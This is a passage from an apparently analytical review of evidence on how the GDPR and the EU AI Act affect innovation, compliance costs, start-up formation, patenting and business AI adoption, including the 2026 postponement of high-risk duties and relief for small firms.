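The evidence on firm size is less settled than the article's abstract, which states that smaller companies bore the main burden. In the 2022 draft, technology firms with fewer than 500 employees lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm, and large technology firms had no significant loss. Across all industries, however, small and large firms lost nearly the same proportion. In the 2024 article, the answer depends on how the researchers measured size:

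- By sales, they found no difference between small and large firms.
- By number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms.
- By total assets, small firms had a significant loss and large firms did not.

Frey and Presidente added EU firms back to the sample for this comparison because non-EU firms that export to Europe tend to be large. They still advise caution because their database, which would not include a two-person company without a patent, contains too few small, young and unproductive firms.

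### New products in Germany

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses data from 2011 to 2020 from a German survey that follows the same firms over time. Because almost every German firm has to obey the GDPR, the study compares firms whose managers said that data protection rules affected their innovation, for better or worse, with similar firms whose managers said the rules did not.

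The affected firms' total innovation output did not change significantly, but its composition did. The share of sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9 points. For a firm with sales of €10 million, that would mean €180,000 more from incremental innovations and €90,000 less from radical ones.

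Blind and colleagues suggest that the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which showed them how to improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. This would be a partial Porter effect. Martin and von Grafenstein offer another explanation, that firms altered their products to comply and then counted the altered versions as innovations. Even firms that complained that the law hampered them had higher sales from incremental innovations, which suggests that they did not value those sales much. Frey and Presidente found a similar pattern among firms in industries that import a lot of digital services from Europe. These firms filed more privacy-related patents, but not more patents in total.

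Managers sorted their own firms into the two groups, which weakens the comparison. A manager who has just abandoned an ambitious project may be more likely to report that data protection affected innovation. That would put more firms with abandoned projects in the affected group and make the law seem to have reduced radical innovation more than it did.

The results by firm size also changed between the draft and the published article. The abstract of the draft, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation in Firms* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), reported that larger and older firms gained more from incremental innovation. The published article attributes the overall shift from radical to incremental innovation mainly to small and young firms. Both versions report that shift, so it is the safer finding.

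One study suggests that rich firms can benefit more. Martin and von Grafenstein describe research by Cao and Kretschmer, who found that American financial corporations with more European business later invested more in machine learning. The law may have forced them to organize their data, which AI also requires. But the study covers only 11 corporations, all very large, and most German firms have far fewer resources.

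### Strict rules or unclear ones?

None of these studies separates the effect of how strict the GDPR is from the effect of how unclear it is. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asks firms about both in its surveys. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, about 80 percent of firms named legal uncertainty as a key challenge, and about as many said the law had made their business more complicated. Six years after enforcement began, nearly 80 percent had not fully implemented it. Bitkom's members would like lighter rules, and its figures are more negative than those of the research institute ZEW. In ZEW's 2019 survey, 35 percent of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, under 5 percent said it had helped, and 40 percent reported no effect.

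The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, wants legislators to relax the rules on collecting, using and sharing data, and expects little from easing only the paperwork. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks much of the harm comes from firms and public bodies not knowing what the law already allows. For example, the GDPR presumes that research, including private research, is compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected. The law also provides for codes of conduct and certificates that would let firms know whether they comply, but the authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them.

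If von Grafenstein is right, better guidance would recover some of the lost innovation without weakening privacy. The FDA achieved something similar when it published guidance for device makers. But nobody has yet measured what happens to firms when a European regulator clarifies the GDPR without changing its requirements.

### Compliance work and size thresholds

Studies of other regulations show that small firms do not always bear the heaviest burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated from job records that American employers spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bills between 2002 and 2014 on work that government rules require. The share was highest for employers with around 500 employees and lower for smaller and larger ones.

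Fixed compliance costs would explain the decline above 500 employees. The lower share among small employers probably reflects exemptions and lighter enforcement. The estimate also covers only employees' pay, so it excludes lawyers' fees and the time owners spend on forms, both of which probably matter more in small businesses.

The GDPR gives small firms less relief. It exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, unless the processing is risky, involves sensitive data or is more than occasional. A shop that keeps a customer list or runs a monthly payroll would struggle to show that its processing is only occasional, so the exemption probably does little to reduce the gap that Demirer and colleagues found.

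More generous exemptions can discourage firms from growing. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied France, where many labour rules, including a duty to share profits with staff, applied to firms with 50 or more employees. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the proportion of firms with patents dropped sharply just below the threshold. Firms there also responded less when demand for their products grew. The paper estimates that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent.

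Suppose a firm with 49 employees has an idea that would bring in €50,000 a year but require two more workers, and that the rules for larger firms would cost it €80,000 a year. It would reject the idea, although a firm with 30 employees would accept it. If the idea were worth €500,000 a year, both firms would go ahead. This explains why the French threshold discouraged mostly minor inventions. The GDPR seems to have discouraged more radical ones in Germany, perhaps because restrictions on data can rule out an ambitious product altogether. The exemptions that AI laws give small firms could have the same effect as the French threshold.

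### A small average cost and a large loss of entrants

These estimates seem to conflict with the finding that launches of new apps fell by nearly half. Part of the reason is that the app estimate is probably too high, because Google tightened its screening in the same months. The rest is mostly that the researchers measured different things. Averages across existing firms mostly reflect firms that can afford to comply, while a fixed cost mainly deters projects that were barely worth starting.

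Both results can hold in the same market, as an invented example shows. Ten established firms have costs of €9.9 million each, and developers plan 100 new products a year that cost €10,000 each to make. A law then adds €3,000 to the costs of every firm and every new product. Half of the planned products would have made less than €3,000 in profit, so their developers drop them. The law costs the ten firms and the developers of the 50 remaining products €180,000 in total, or 0.18 percent of their combined costs. Researchers would find a trivial burden if they studied the accounts and a 50 percent fall if they counted launches.

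The dropped products accounted for only half a percent of spending in this market, so the initial loss looks minor. The long-term loss depends on how many of them would have grown. The app study suggests that some would have, because it found that successful launches fell almost as much as launches overall.

The two kinds of study also cover different people. Demirer and colleagues followed firms that had used a cloud service continuously for at least a year, and Frey and Presidente followed firms with patents, while many of the app developers were hobbyists. A low average cost for established firms is therefore weak evidence that a rule has spared newcomers. Direct evidence would require records of people who considered starting a business and decided against it, which no company database contains. The closest substitute is the survey of German app developers, some of whom had shelved a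 finished app because of the law.

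## The EU AI Act: promised certainty, costs and delay, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission made legal certainty one of its main arguments for the AI Act. One of the four objectives in its *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was to "ensure legal certainty to facilitate investment and innovation in AI". The Commission expected developers to invest more once they knew their duties, and buyers to use AI more once they trusted it. Some member states were already considering their own rules, and the Commission argued that differing national laws would create uncertainty and slow the uptake of AI.

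The proposal left much of the detail to official technical standards and guidance that had not yet been written, so the promised certainty depended on them. The Commission said these documents would help firms comply and keep their costs down.

Responses to an earlier public consultation suggest that clarity mattered to the people affected. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 408 position papers from companies, associations and others for *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had ordered. At least 74 said the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement, and about 64 raised concerns about cost.

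### What the Act covers

The Act treats AI differently according to its use and, for the largest models, its capability.

- **Banned uses.** Most of the bans, such as the one on scoring people by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
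- **High-risk systems.** These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and border control. They also include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys.
- **Transparency duties.** Firms must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and developers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Developers of systems already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.
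- **General-purpose models.** These are the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Lawmakers added duties for them during the negotiations, and these began in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and face further duties if a model poses "systemic" risk. The Act presumes such a risk above a compute threshold, a quantity of computation used in training, of 10²⁵ operations.

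Most of the cost falls on providers of high-risk systems, the firms that develop them and sell them under their own name. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, write instructions, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy and robustness. They also need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Before selling a system, they must assess whether it complies. Firms that only use high-risk systems have lighter duties.

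### The 2021 cost estimates

Renda and colleagues broke the planned requirements into tasks, estimated the hours each would take from German government tables, and checked the results with experts. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they arrived at these figures:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
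| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 percent of the development cost. The researchers expected the total to fall by about 36 percent by 2025, to roughly €18,700, because firms would do some of this work without a law and would become quicker at the rest.

Certification would cost extra. An outside body could examine a single system for €16,800 to €23,000, but the researchers doubted that this would be practical because such bodies seldom examined software this way. Setting up and certifying a quality management system instead would cost €193,000 to €330,000, including the first product. Maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year, including a €62,400 salary for one employee to oversee compliance.

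The estimates leave out legal advice, which the researchers found cost €250 to €1,600 an hour. At those rates, 100 hours would cost a firm between €25,000 and €160,000, which could exceed all the per-system costs in the table. Firms need more advice when a rule is hard to interpret, so the official estimate omitted the cost that unclear rules would raise most. It also omitted the income a firm loses while it waits for certification.

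### A provider with 10 employees and one with 1,000

For smaller firms, Renda and colleagues divided certification costs into a part that every firm pays and a part that grows with staff numbers:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

A firm with 50 employees and no existing quality management system would pay an estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That total can be reproduced only by counting the overseer's salary as a fixed cost. In the cheapest case, fixed costs are then about €167,000 and variable costs about €97,000 per 100 employees, so a firm with 10 employees would pay at least €177,000.

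The formula covers firms with up to 100 employees. The table below extends it to a provider with 1,000 by assuming that set-up costs keep growing in proportion to staff, and that the firm sells ten high-risk systems and employs ten overseers. These assumptions probably overstate the large firm's costs. The table also assumes that both providers earn €200,000 in revenue per employee, and its figures include the €29,277 for each system.

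| First-year cost | 10 employees, one system | Share of revenue | 1,000 employees, ten systems | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality management | €98,000–160,000 | 4.9–8.0% | €1.0–1.6 million | 0.5–0.8% |
| Costs of the systems themselves | €36,000–50,000 | 1.8–2.5% | €423,000–668,000 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Yearly audit and oversight | €71,400 | 3.6% | €633,000 | 0.3% |
| Total | €206,000–281,000 | 10–14% | €2.1–2.9 million | 1.0–1.5% |

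As a share of revenue, the small provider pays about ten times as much as the large one, even though the large one has ten times as many systems to certify.

The small provider's burden is probably lower than this under current law. Among the listed uses, the Act involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, so a provider of hiring software would avoid the audit fees. Its founder could also oversee compliance part-time. Without audit fees and with only a tenth of the overseer's salary, its compliance costs would fall to between 5 and 8 percent of revenue. The large provider would still pay about 1 percent if it also avoided the audits.

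The small provider pays most of its compliance costs before it sells anything. Once it has a quality management system, bringing a second AI system into compliance costs only €36,000 to €50,000. Renda and colleagues expected this to deter new entrants while leaving existing providers with nearly the same incentive to develop more systems. Some of the firms they interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. They still concluded that the effect on the survival of small firms would be moderate, partly because complying with the GDPR had cost only €330 to €495 per employee. That is a poor comparison for a firm with 10 employees, which would have paid at most €4,950 for the GDPR but would pay at least €36,000 for even a second AI system.

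### The dispute over the total

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose work ITIF also publishes, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) that the act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Renda and colleagues had estimated €1.45 billion for the EU in 2025, including certification.

CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied that its critics had misused the 17 percent figure. The main costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of all AI systems, and the full 17 percent applies only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements.

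These two assumptions greatly change the estimated cost. If European firms invest €10 billion in AI and 17 percent applies to all of it, compliance costs €1.7 billion. If only a tenth of the investment is in high-risk systems, the cost is €170 million. If firms would also do 36 percent of the compliance work anyway, the cost falls to about €110 million. The Center for Data Innovation argued that the high-risk category was much broader, because the Act would cover more than a third of the non-financial economy by value. But a sector can contain some high-risk uses without most of its AI being high-risk.

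The parties also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's study, says that the estimate includes it. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading, because most firms making AI already had such a system. This is a weak reason to leave the cost out entirely, because Renda and colleagues thought that small firms were less likely to have one, and estimated that even a firm with one would pay €118,000 to €175,000 to upgrade it and certify its first product.

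The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that a business with up to 50 employees could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this was false. The study's upper estimate for a firm with 50 employees was €319,000, so the claim was about 25% too high. The €400,000 figure is close to the upper estimate for a firm with 100 employees, €401,450.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40 percent, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent. The 40 percent figure holds only for the first year, after which the €71,400 annual cost would take about 7 percent of the same firm's profits. The calculation also applies only to the small minority of firms that sell high-risk AI.

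Intellera (2022), an Italian consultancy, favoured the Act and considered regulation the only way to achieve trustworthy AI, but warned that compliance costs could cripple Europe's small firms.

None of these estimates tests the Commission's claim about certainty. The UK government's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for Artificial Intelligence Governance* points out that the Commission's study calculated only compliance costs. The study did not estimate how the law would affect consumer trust or market uncertainty, which were central to the argument for passing it.

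### Late standards and a late postponement

The problems that later delayed the Act were already visible in 2021. Renda and colleagues warned that there were no widely accepted standards for AI and that qualified assessors were in extremely short supply. They called it almost futile to estimate the one-off costs for the EU economy without defined requirements and testing procedures.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines in 2025, and several governments were late to name the authorities that would enforce the law.

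The European Commission acknowledged that these delays could raise firms' costs and slow innovation when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025. It also listed a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, including those on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission estimated that its changes would save €297 million to €433 million, but did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

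The Commission wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the two dates, so providers know their duties will not begin earlier, which they could not have known under the Commission's version. Under either version, the standards might still be unavailable on those dates.

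Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disputes over AI in regulated products delayed them, according to COBALT. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

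From November to May, a provider of hiring software had to guess whether to finish preparing for the August deadline. After negotiators agreed on the delay, the provider could be fairly confident of it, but only the final law removed the old deadline.

The new timetable leaves little time between the remaining guidance and the duties it explains:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws |
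| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox per member state, alone or shared, and Commission rules to reduce duplicate duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

If the Commission meets its deadlines, providers of hiring software will receive the monitoring template three months before they need it. Commission guidance and standards may settle the larger questions sooner, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard.

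Some of the 2026 amendments made the law clearer. The European Union conceded that the original definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk, was not clear enough for providers to apply. Under the new wording, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This change also reduces the number of products covered, so any later rise in investment could come from clearer wording or lighter regulation.

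Lawmakers gave makers of industrial machinery a different kind of relief by moving most of these companies' AI duties from the Act to the EU's machinery law. The Commission has until August 2028 to add matching requirements to that law, so the manufacturers do not yet know exactly what it will require.

### Who gained and who lost from the delay

The delay most clearly helped providers of hiring, credit and similar software that had not yet prepared. Their duties now begin 16 months later. At €71,400 a year for audit and oversight, a 10-person provider saves up to about €95,000 over that time, and it can also postpone the cost of setting up a quality management system. Clancy reported that European banks welcomed the delay too.

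The delay took away some of the advantage of firms that had already prepared. Suppose two small providers sell competing hiring software. One spent €130,000 on quality management in 2025 to be ready for August 2026, while the other spent nothing and planned to leave the market. The second can now keep selling until December 2027 without that expense, and may undercut the first on price. The first provider will also have to redo some of its work if the final standards differ from what it expected. Its preparation may still help it win cautious customers or comply more quickly later.

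Any assessment firms and consultants that had hired staff for August 2026 also lost business, at least temporarily. Job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for the Act's protections, including accuracy tests and measures against bias, and no estimate of the delay's savings accounts for that wait.

The delay also makes an exemption for older systems more valuable. A high-risk system that is on sale before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. Under the amended Act, a type and model counts as on sale once the provider has lawfully sold a single unit, so the provider can go on selling identical units. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

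A provider that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore sell it in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties, while a newcomer that launches in January 2028 must comply at once. At the costs estimated above, the newcomer would spend at least €100,000 more in its first year. Established cement producers gained a similar advantage in Ryan's study. The exemption helps any firm already on the market, large or small, so a start-up has good reason to launch before December 2027.

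This advantage may not last long, because AI developers often update their products and a significant design change ends the exemption. To keep it, some providers may put off significant improvements. Their software may then fall behind, and innovation would slow in the systems that the Act considers most sensitive.

The postponement may also make future deadlines less believable. Firms that ignored the August 2026 date saved the money that others spent preparing for it. Under Bernanke's theory, firms wait when they expect to learn something useful, and they have now learned that waiting can lead lawmakers to postpone a deadline. A provider deciding in 2027 whether to prepare will have to consider that the duties might be postponed again.

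### Relief for small and medium-sized firms

The original Act gave some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets. The 2026 amendments extended much of this relief to small mid-caps, which are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees. The aim was to keep growing firms from suddenly facing the rules for large companies. French labour law had created a similar problem for firms that reached 50 employees.

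| Measure | Who qualifies | Cost it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter form for technical documentation | SMEs and, since 2026, small mid-caps | Staff time spent on documents |
| Quality management in proportion to the firm's size | All providers, particularly SMEs and small mid-caps | Set-up and running costs |
| Simplified versions of some quality management duties | SMEs with no partner or linked companies (before 2026, only firms with fewer than 10 employees) | Set-up costs |
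| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and, since 2026, small mid-caps | Risk of a ruinous fine |
| Priority access to the planned EU-level sandbox | SMEs and small mid-caps | Cost of finding out what the law requires |

The simplified quality management duties could matter most, because setting up a quality management system is a new provider's largest single cost. A firm with 10 employees did not qualify for them before 2026 but now can. The firm must be independent, though, which could exclude a start-up if a large company owns a quarter of its shares.

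The size of the saving depends on guidelines the Commission still has to write. A 10-person provider would pay €44,000 to €88,000 to set up quality management, before audits and training, and €5,500 to €16,500 to document its first system, according to the 2021 estimates. If the simplified versions halved both costs, the total in the earlier table would fall from 10–14 percent of revenue to about 9–11 percent. The provider would still have to test its system, check its data and arrange human oversight, because the Act requires the same level of protection from firms of every size.

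The limit on fines could be worth more to a mid-sized firm. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but SMEs and small mid-caps face the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with revenue of €100 million now faces a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum costs the firm nothing and may reassure its investors, but it also weakens the incentive to comply.

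Other changes save little money. The amended Act requires less information from providers that register a system they have judged not to be high-risk, but Renda and colleagues had estimated the registration fee at only €200 per product. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI is now a duty to support their learning, with no set level to reach.

Regulatory sandboxes are meant to reduce uncertainty rather than the cost of meeting the requirements. Under the Act, a firm that agrees on a testing plan with the authorities and follows it in good faith avoids fines. The deadline for national sandboxes was postponed by a year to August 2027, which leaves firms only four months to test hiring software before the high-risk duties begin.

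The Commission expected the EU-level sandbox to open in 2028, after those duties start. It will cover only systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or incorporated in a very large online platform. Few small firms make such systems, so priority access will help few of them. National sandboxes should suit more small firms, but the British evidence on whether sandboxes help firms raise money is disputed.

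## First evidence on AI investment, invention and business use, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so researchers have studied what changed after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when firms knew roughly what it would require but did not have to comply. Statistical offices have counted the firms that use AI and asked some of the others why they do not. The closest thing to a sudden, binding AI rule was Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023, which lasted about four weeks.

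### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević (*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, 2026) used data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting before and after three EU policies: the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a climate programme that the Commission announced in 2019. The table shows how much applications grew between the two periods.

| Policy and technology | Periods compared | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
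|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act: core AI, such as neural networks | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

European applications rose in all three fields, faster than American ones in climate technology and AI but more slowly in privacy technology. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the policies suppressed innovation, and that the Green Deal and the AI Act encouraged it because the EU combined them with subsidies.

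The AI figures are weak evidence about the AI Act. They compare a five-year average with a single year, 2021, in a fast-growing field. Steady annual growth of 28 percent in European AI patents and 23 percent in American ones, with no effect from any law, would have produced almost the same figures. Much of the research behind patents filed in 2021 must also have begun before the Act was proposed that April. At most, the figures show that Europeans did not stop filing AI patents in the year they learned that a law was coming.

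Subsidies also make it hard to isolate the effect of regulation. Tomić and Dragičević included both in the same calculation, but the two had risen together so closely (a correlation above 0.95) that the results were unstable. They therefore treat the GDPR, which came with no matching subsidies, as the cleanest test of regulation alone. Europe also did worst in this case, with growth 25 percentage points below the American rate.

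Tomić and Dragičević argue that this gap reverses if one counts only high-quality patents. When they kept only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, European privacy patents grew by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. But this filter favors international teams, which are easier to form in Europe. A team from France, Belgium and the Netherlands would pass, but one from California, Texas and New York would not. They also suggest that the filter removes weak American patents filed only at home. However, all the applications in the data went to the European Patent Office, so any American firm in the sample was already seeking protection abroad.

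Their other test, synthetic control, compares the EU with a weighted mix of countries that had a similar record before the policy. For privacy patents, the best match was 70 percent United States and 30 percent Japan. After the GDPR, the share of privacy technology in the EU was 4.6 percentage points lower than in the mix. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for eleven other countries as if each had passed the law, and the EU's gap ranked third out of twelve. This is not statistically significant, but no result could have been, because even a first-place ranking would occur by chance one time in twelve and the usual limit is one in twenty. For the AI Act, the same method gives a gain of 3.8 points, which ranked seventh and rests on one year of data.

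#### The 2 percent figure

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, that regulatory stringency explains only about 2 percent of the gap between Europe and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP. They attribute 51 percent to fragmented capital markets, 48 percent to the mix of industries and 34 percent to public research spending. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because they overlap.

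The estimate for stringency ranges from −4 to about 10 percent, so it is small even at the upper end. But the measure is the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which rates how far a country's general rules restrict competition and does not cover the GDPR or the AI Act. The finding is evidence against the claim that Europe's older rules on competition explain why it does less research, but it has little bearing on rules for AI. Some of the fragmentation in capital markets also comes from differences between national laws, so the calculation may attribute some effects of regulation to capital markets.

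The study also disputes the claim that AI inventors are leaving Europe for America. In 2022, European applicants filed about 98 AI patents on the work of inventors living in the United States, and American applicants filed about 77 on the work of inventors living in the EU. However, these records cannot show whether people have left, because they list where an inventor lives now. A French engineer who has moved to California counts as an American inventor. Europe's surplus on this measure also shrank from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

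Better patent data would still not show whether anyone uses an invention or how many would-be founders never start a company. The declines researchers found after the GDPR were in new apps and early funding rounds.

### New firms and venture funding

After the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the formation of AI firms in the EU declined significantly relative to the US, according to Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. The difference-in-differences estimate held up in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world. It comes from student research, so it carries less weight than a journal article, but it is one of the few estimates of how the Act affected the entry of new firms.

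At most, the decline reflects expectations about the law, because no AI duties applied before 2025. The proposal raised both the likely cost of selling AI in Europe and uncertainty about the final law's contents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the strictness of the rules and how much from uncertainty.

Other causes are possible. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the investment boom that followed favoured American firms. Crunchbase may also add young European firms late, as it may have done with European deals after the GDPR. The same data show only a slight and temporary effect from the GDPR, which was already in force and carried large fines. The proposed AI Act was not yet binding, so it seems unlikely to have deterred more founders than the GDPR did, although it is aimed more directly at AI firms.

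Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on AI-enabled medical devices to compare approvals, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. Medical device makers already need approval before they can sell in Europe, so the prospect of more requirements may have mattered less to them than to makers of hiring software. Device makers' duties under the Act are also the last to begin.

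The result is hard to interpret because the EU's stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, about a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Either change could have caused a fall in approvals, and if approvals did not fall, something else may have been pushing them up. This study also measures the response to expected rules.

#### Where the money goes

Total venture capital funding for AI is much lower in Europe than in the United States. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, American firms received about 75 percent of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 ($194 billion). Firms in the EU received 6 percent ($15.8 billion), and firms in China and in Britain about 5 percent each.

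A few very large deals inflate the total. The five largest were worth nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture capital, while half of all deals were for $5 million or less. But leaving out those five would raise the EU's share only to about 8 percent, even if all five went to American firms. The largest deals therefore explain little of the gap, and the figures don't show what caused it. Britain, which had no comprehensive AI law in 2025, attracted $13.8 billion. That was almost as much as the EU attracted, though Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population. But three deals made up about half of Britain's total, and London was a financial centre long before anyone proposed an AI law.

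The totals also vary too much from year to year for a simple before-and-after comparison. Worldwide AI venture capital fell from $257 billion in 2021 to $124 billion in 2023, then returned to $259 billion in 2025. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when funding was at a peak, so funding would have fallen afterwards whatever the EU did.

Venture capital is only part of AI investment. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that companies and public bodies in the EU may have invested up to €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023, more than twice the venture capital AI firms raised worldwide that year.

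### Business use of AI

AI use by European firms grew quickly as the Act was taking effect. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, 7.7 percent used AI in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The share was 8 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 157,000 firms by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A little of the rise comes from a wider definition, because the survey counted eight types of AI technology in 2025 and seven before.

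More recent figures are higher. *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, puts the share of German firms using AI at 37 percent in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps in the EU used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps to organise work. Some of that software is not AI, so the figure is not comparable with Eurostat's.

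This growth does not show that the Act encouraged firms to use AI, because ChatGPT and its rivals arrived in the same years. Use might have grown faster without the Act. The differences between member states suggest that other factors matter more. In 2025 only 5.2 percent of Romanian firms and 8.6 percent of Bulgarian firms used AI, although the Act covers them on the same terms as firms elsewhere in the EU.

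The gap in AI use between large and small EU firms grew from 24 to 38 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. In 2025, 55 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17 percent of firms with 10 to 49. Large firms usually take up new technology first, and most business uses of AI fall outside the high-risk category, so the gap may not be due to regulation, although critics of regulation would expect one. In Germany, where AI use is more common, the gap was 40 points in 2026 (73 percent against 33 percent). Large German firms were about 2.2 times as likely as small ones to use AI, compared with 3.2 times in the EU in 2025.

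### What non-users name as obstacles

Eurostat also asks why firms that have considered AI do not use it, and firms can give more than one reason. Uncertainty about the law is the second most common reason, behind a lack of skills and well ahead of cost.

| Reason given in 2025 | Share of firms that considered AI but do not use it | Share of all firms (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
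| Lack of clarity about the legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| Costs too high | 38.4% | 4.3% |
| AI not useful for the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The two columns describe the same answers. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains that only 11.1 percent of EU firms had considered AI without using it. The right-hand column multiplies the shares by that figure to show them as a percentage of all EU firms. Legal doubt can therefore look important, at 54 percent of the firms that considered AI without using it, or trivial, at 6 percent of all firms. Eurostat did not ask the remaining firms, about 69 percent of the total, why they had never considered AI.

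These answers give a rough upper limit on how much legal clarity alone could raise AI use in the short run. About 30 percent of the firms in the left-hand column did not mention a lack of expertise. Even if all of them mentioned legal doubt, they would make up only 3.3 percent of all EU firms, whereas AI use grew by 12 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The other firms that mentioned legal doubt also lack expertise, which a clearer law would not give them. The limit leaves out firms that have never considered AI but might if the law were simpler, and firms that already use it but might use it for more. It also depends on firms' answers being accurate, though a manager may find it easier to blame the law than to admit to a lack of interest.

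Legal doubt does not seem to be particular to small firms. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that lack of legal clarity held back 7.5 percent of all firms with 50 to 249 employees and 8.1 percent of all larger ones, while cost held back 5.7 and 5.5 percent. A large firm has more lawyers to resolve doubts, but also more customers, more data and more to lose from a mistake.

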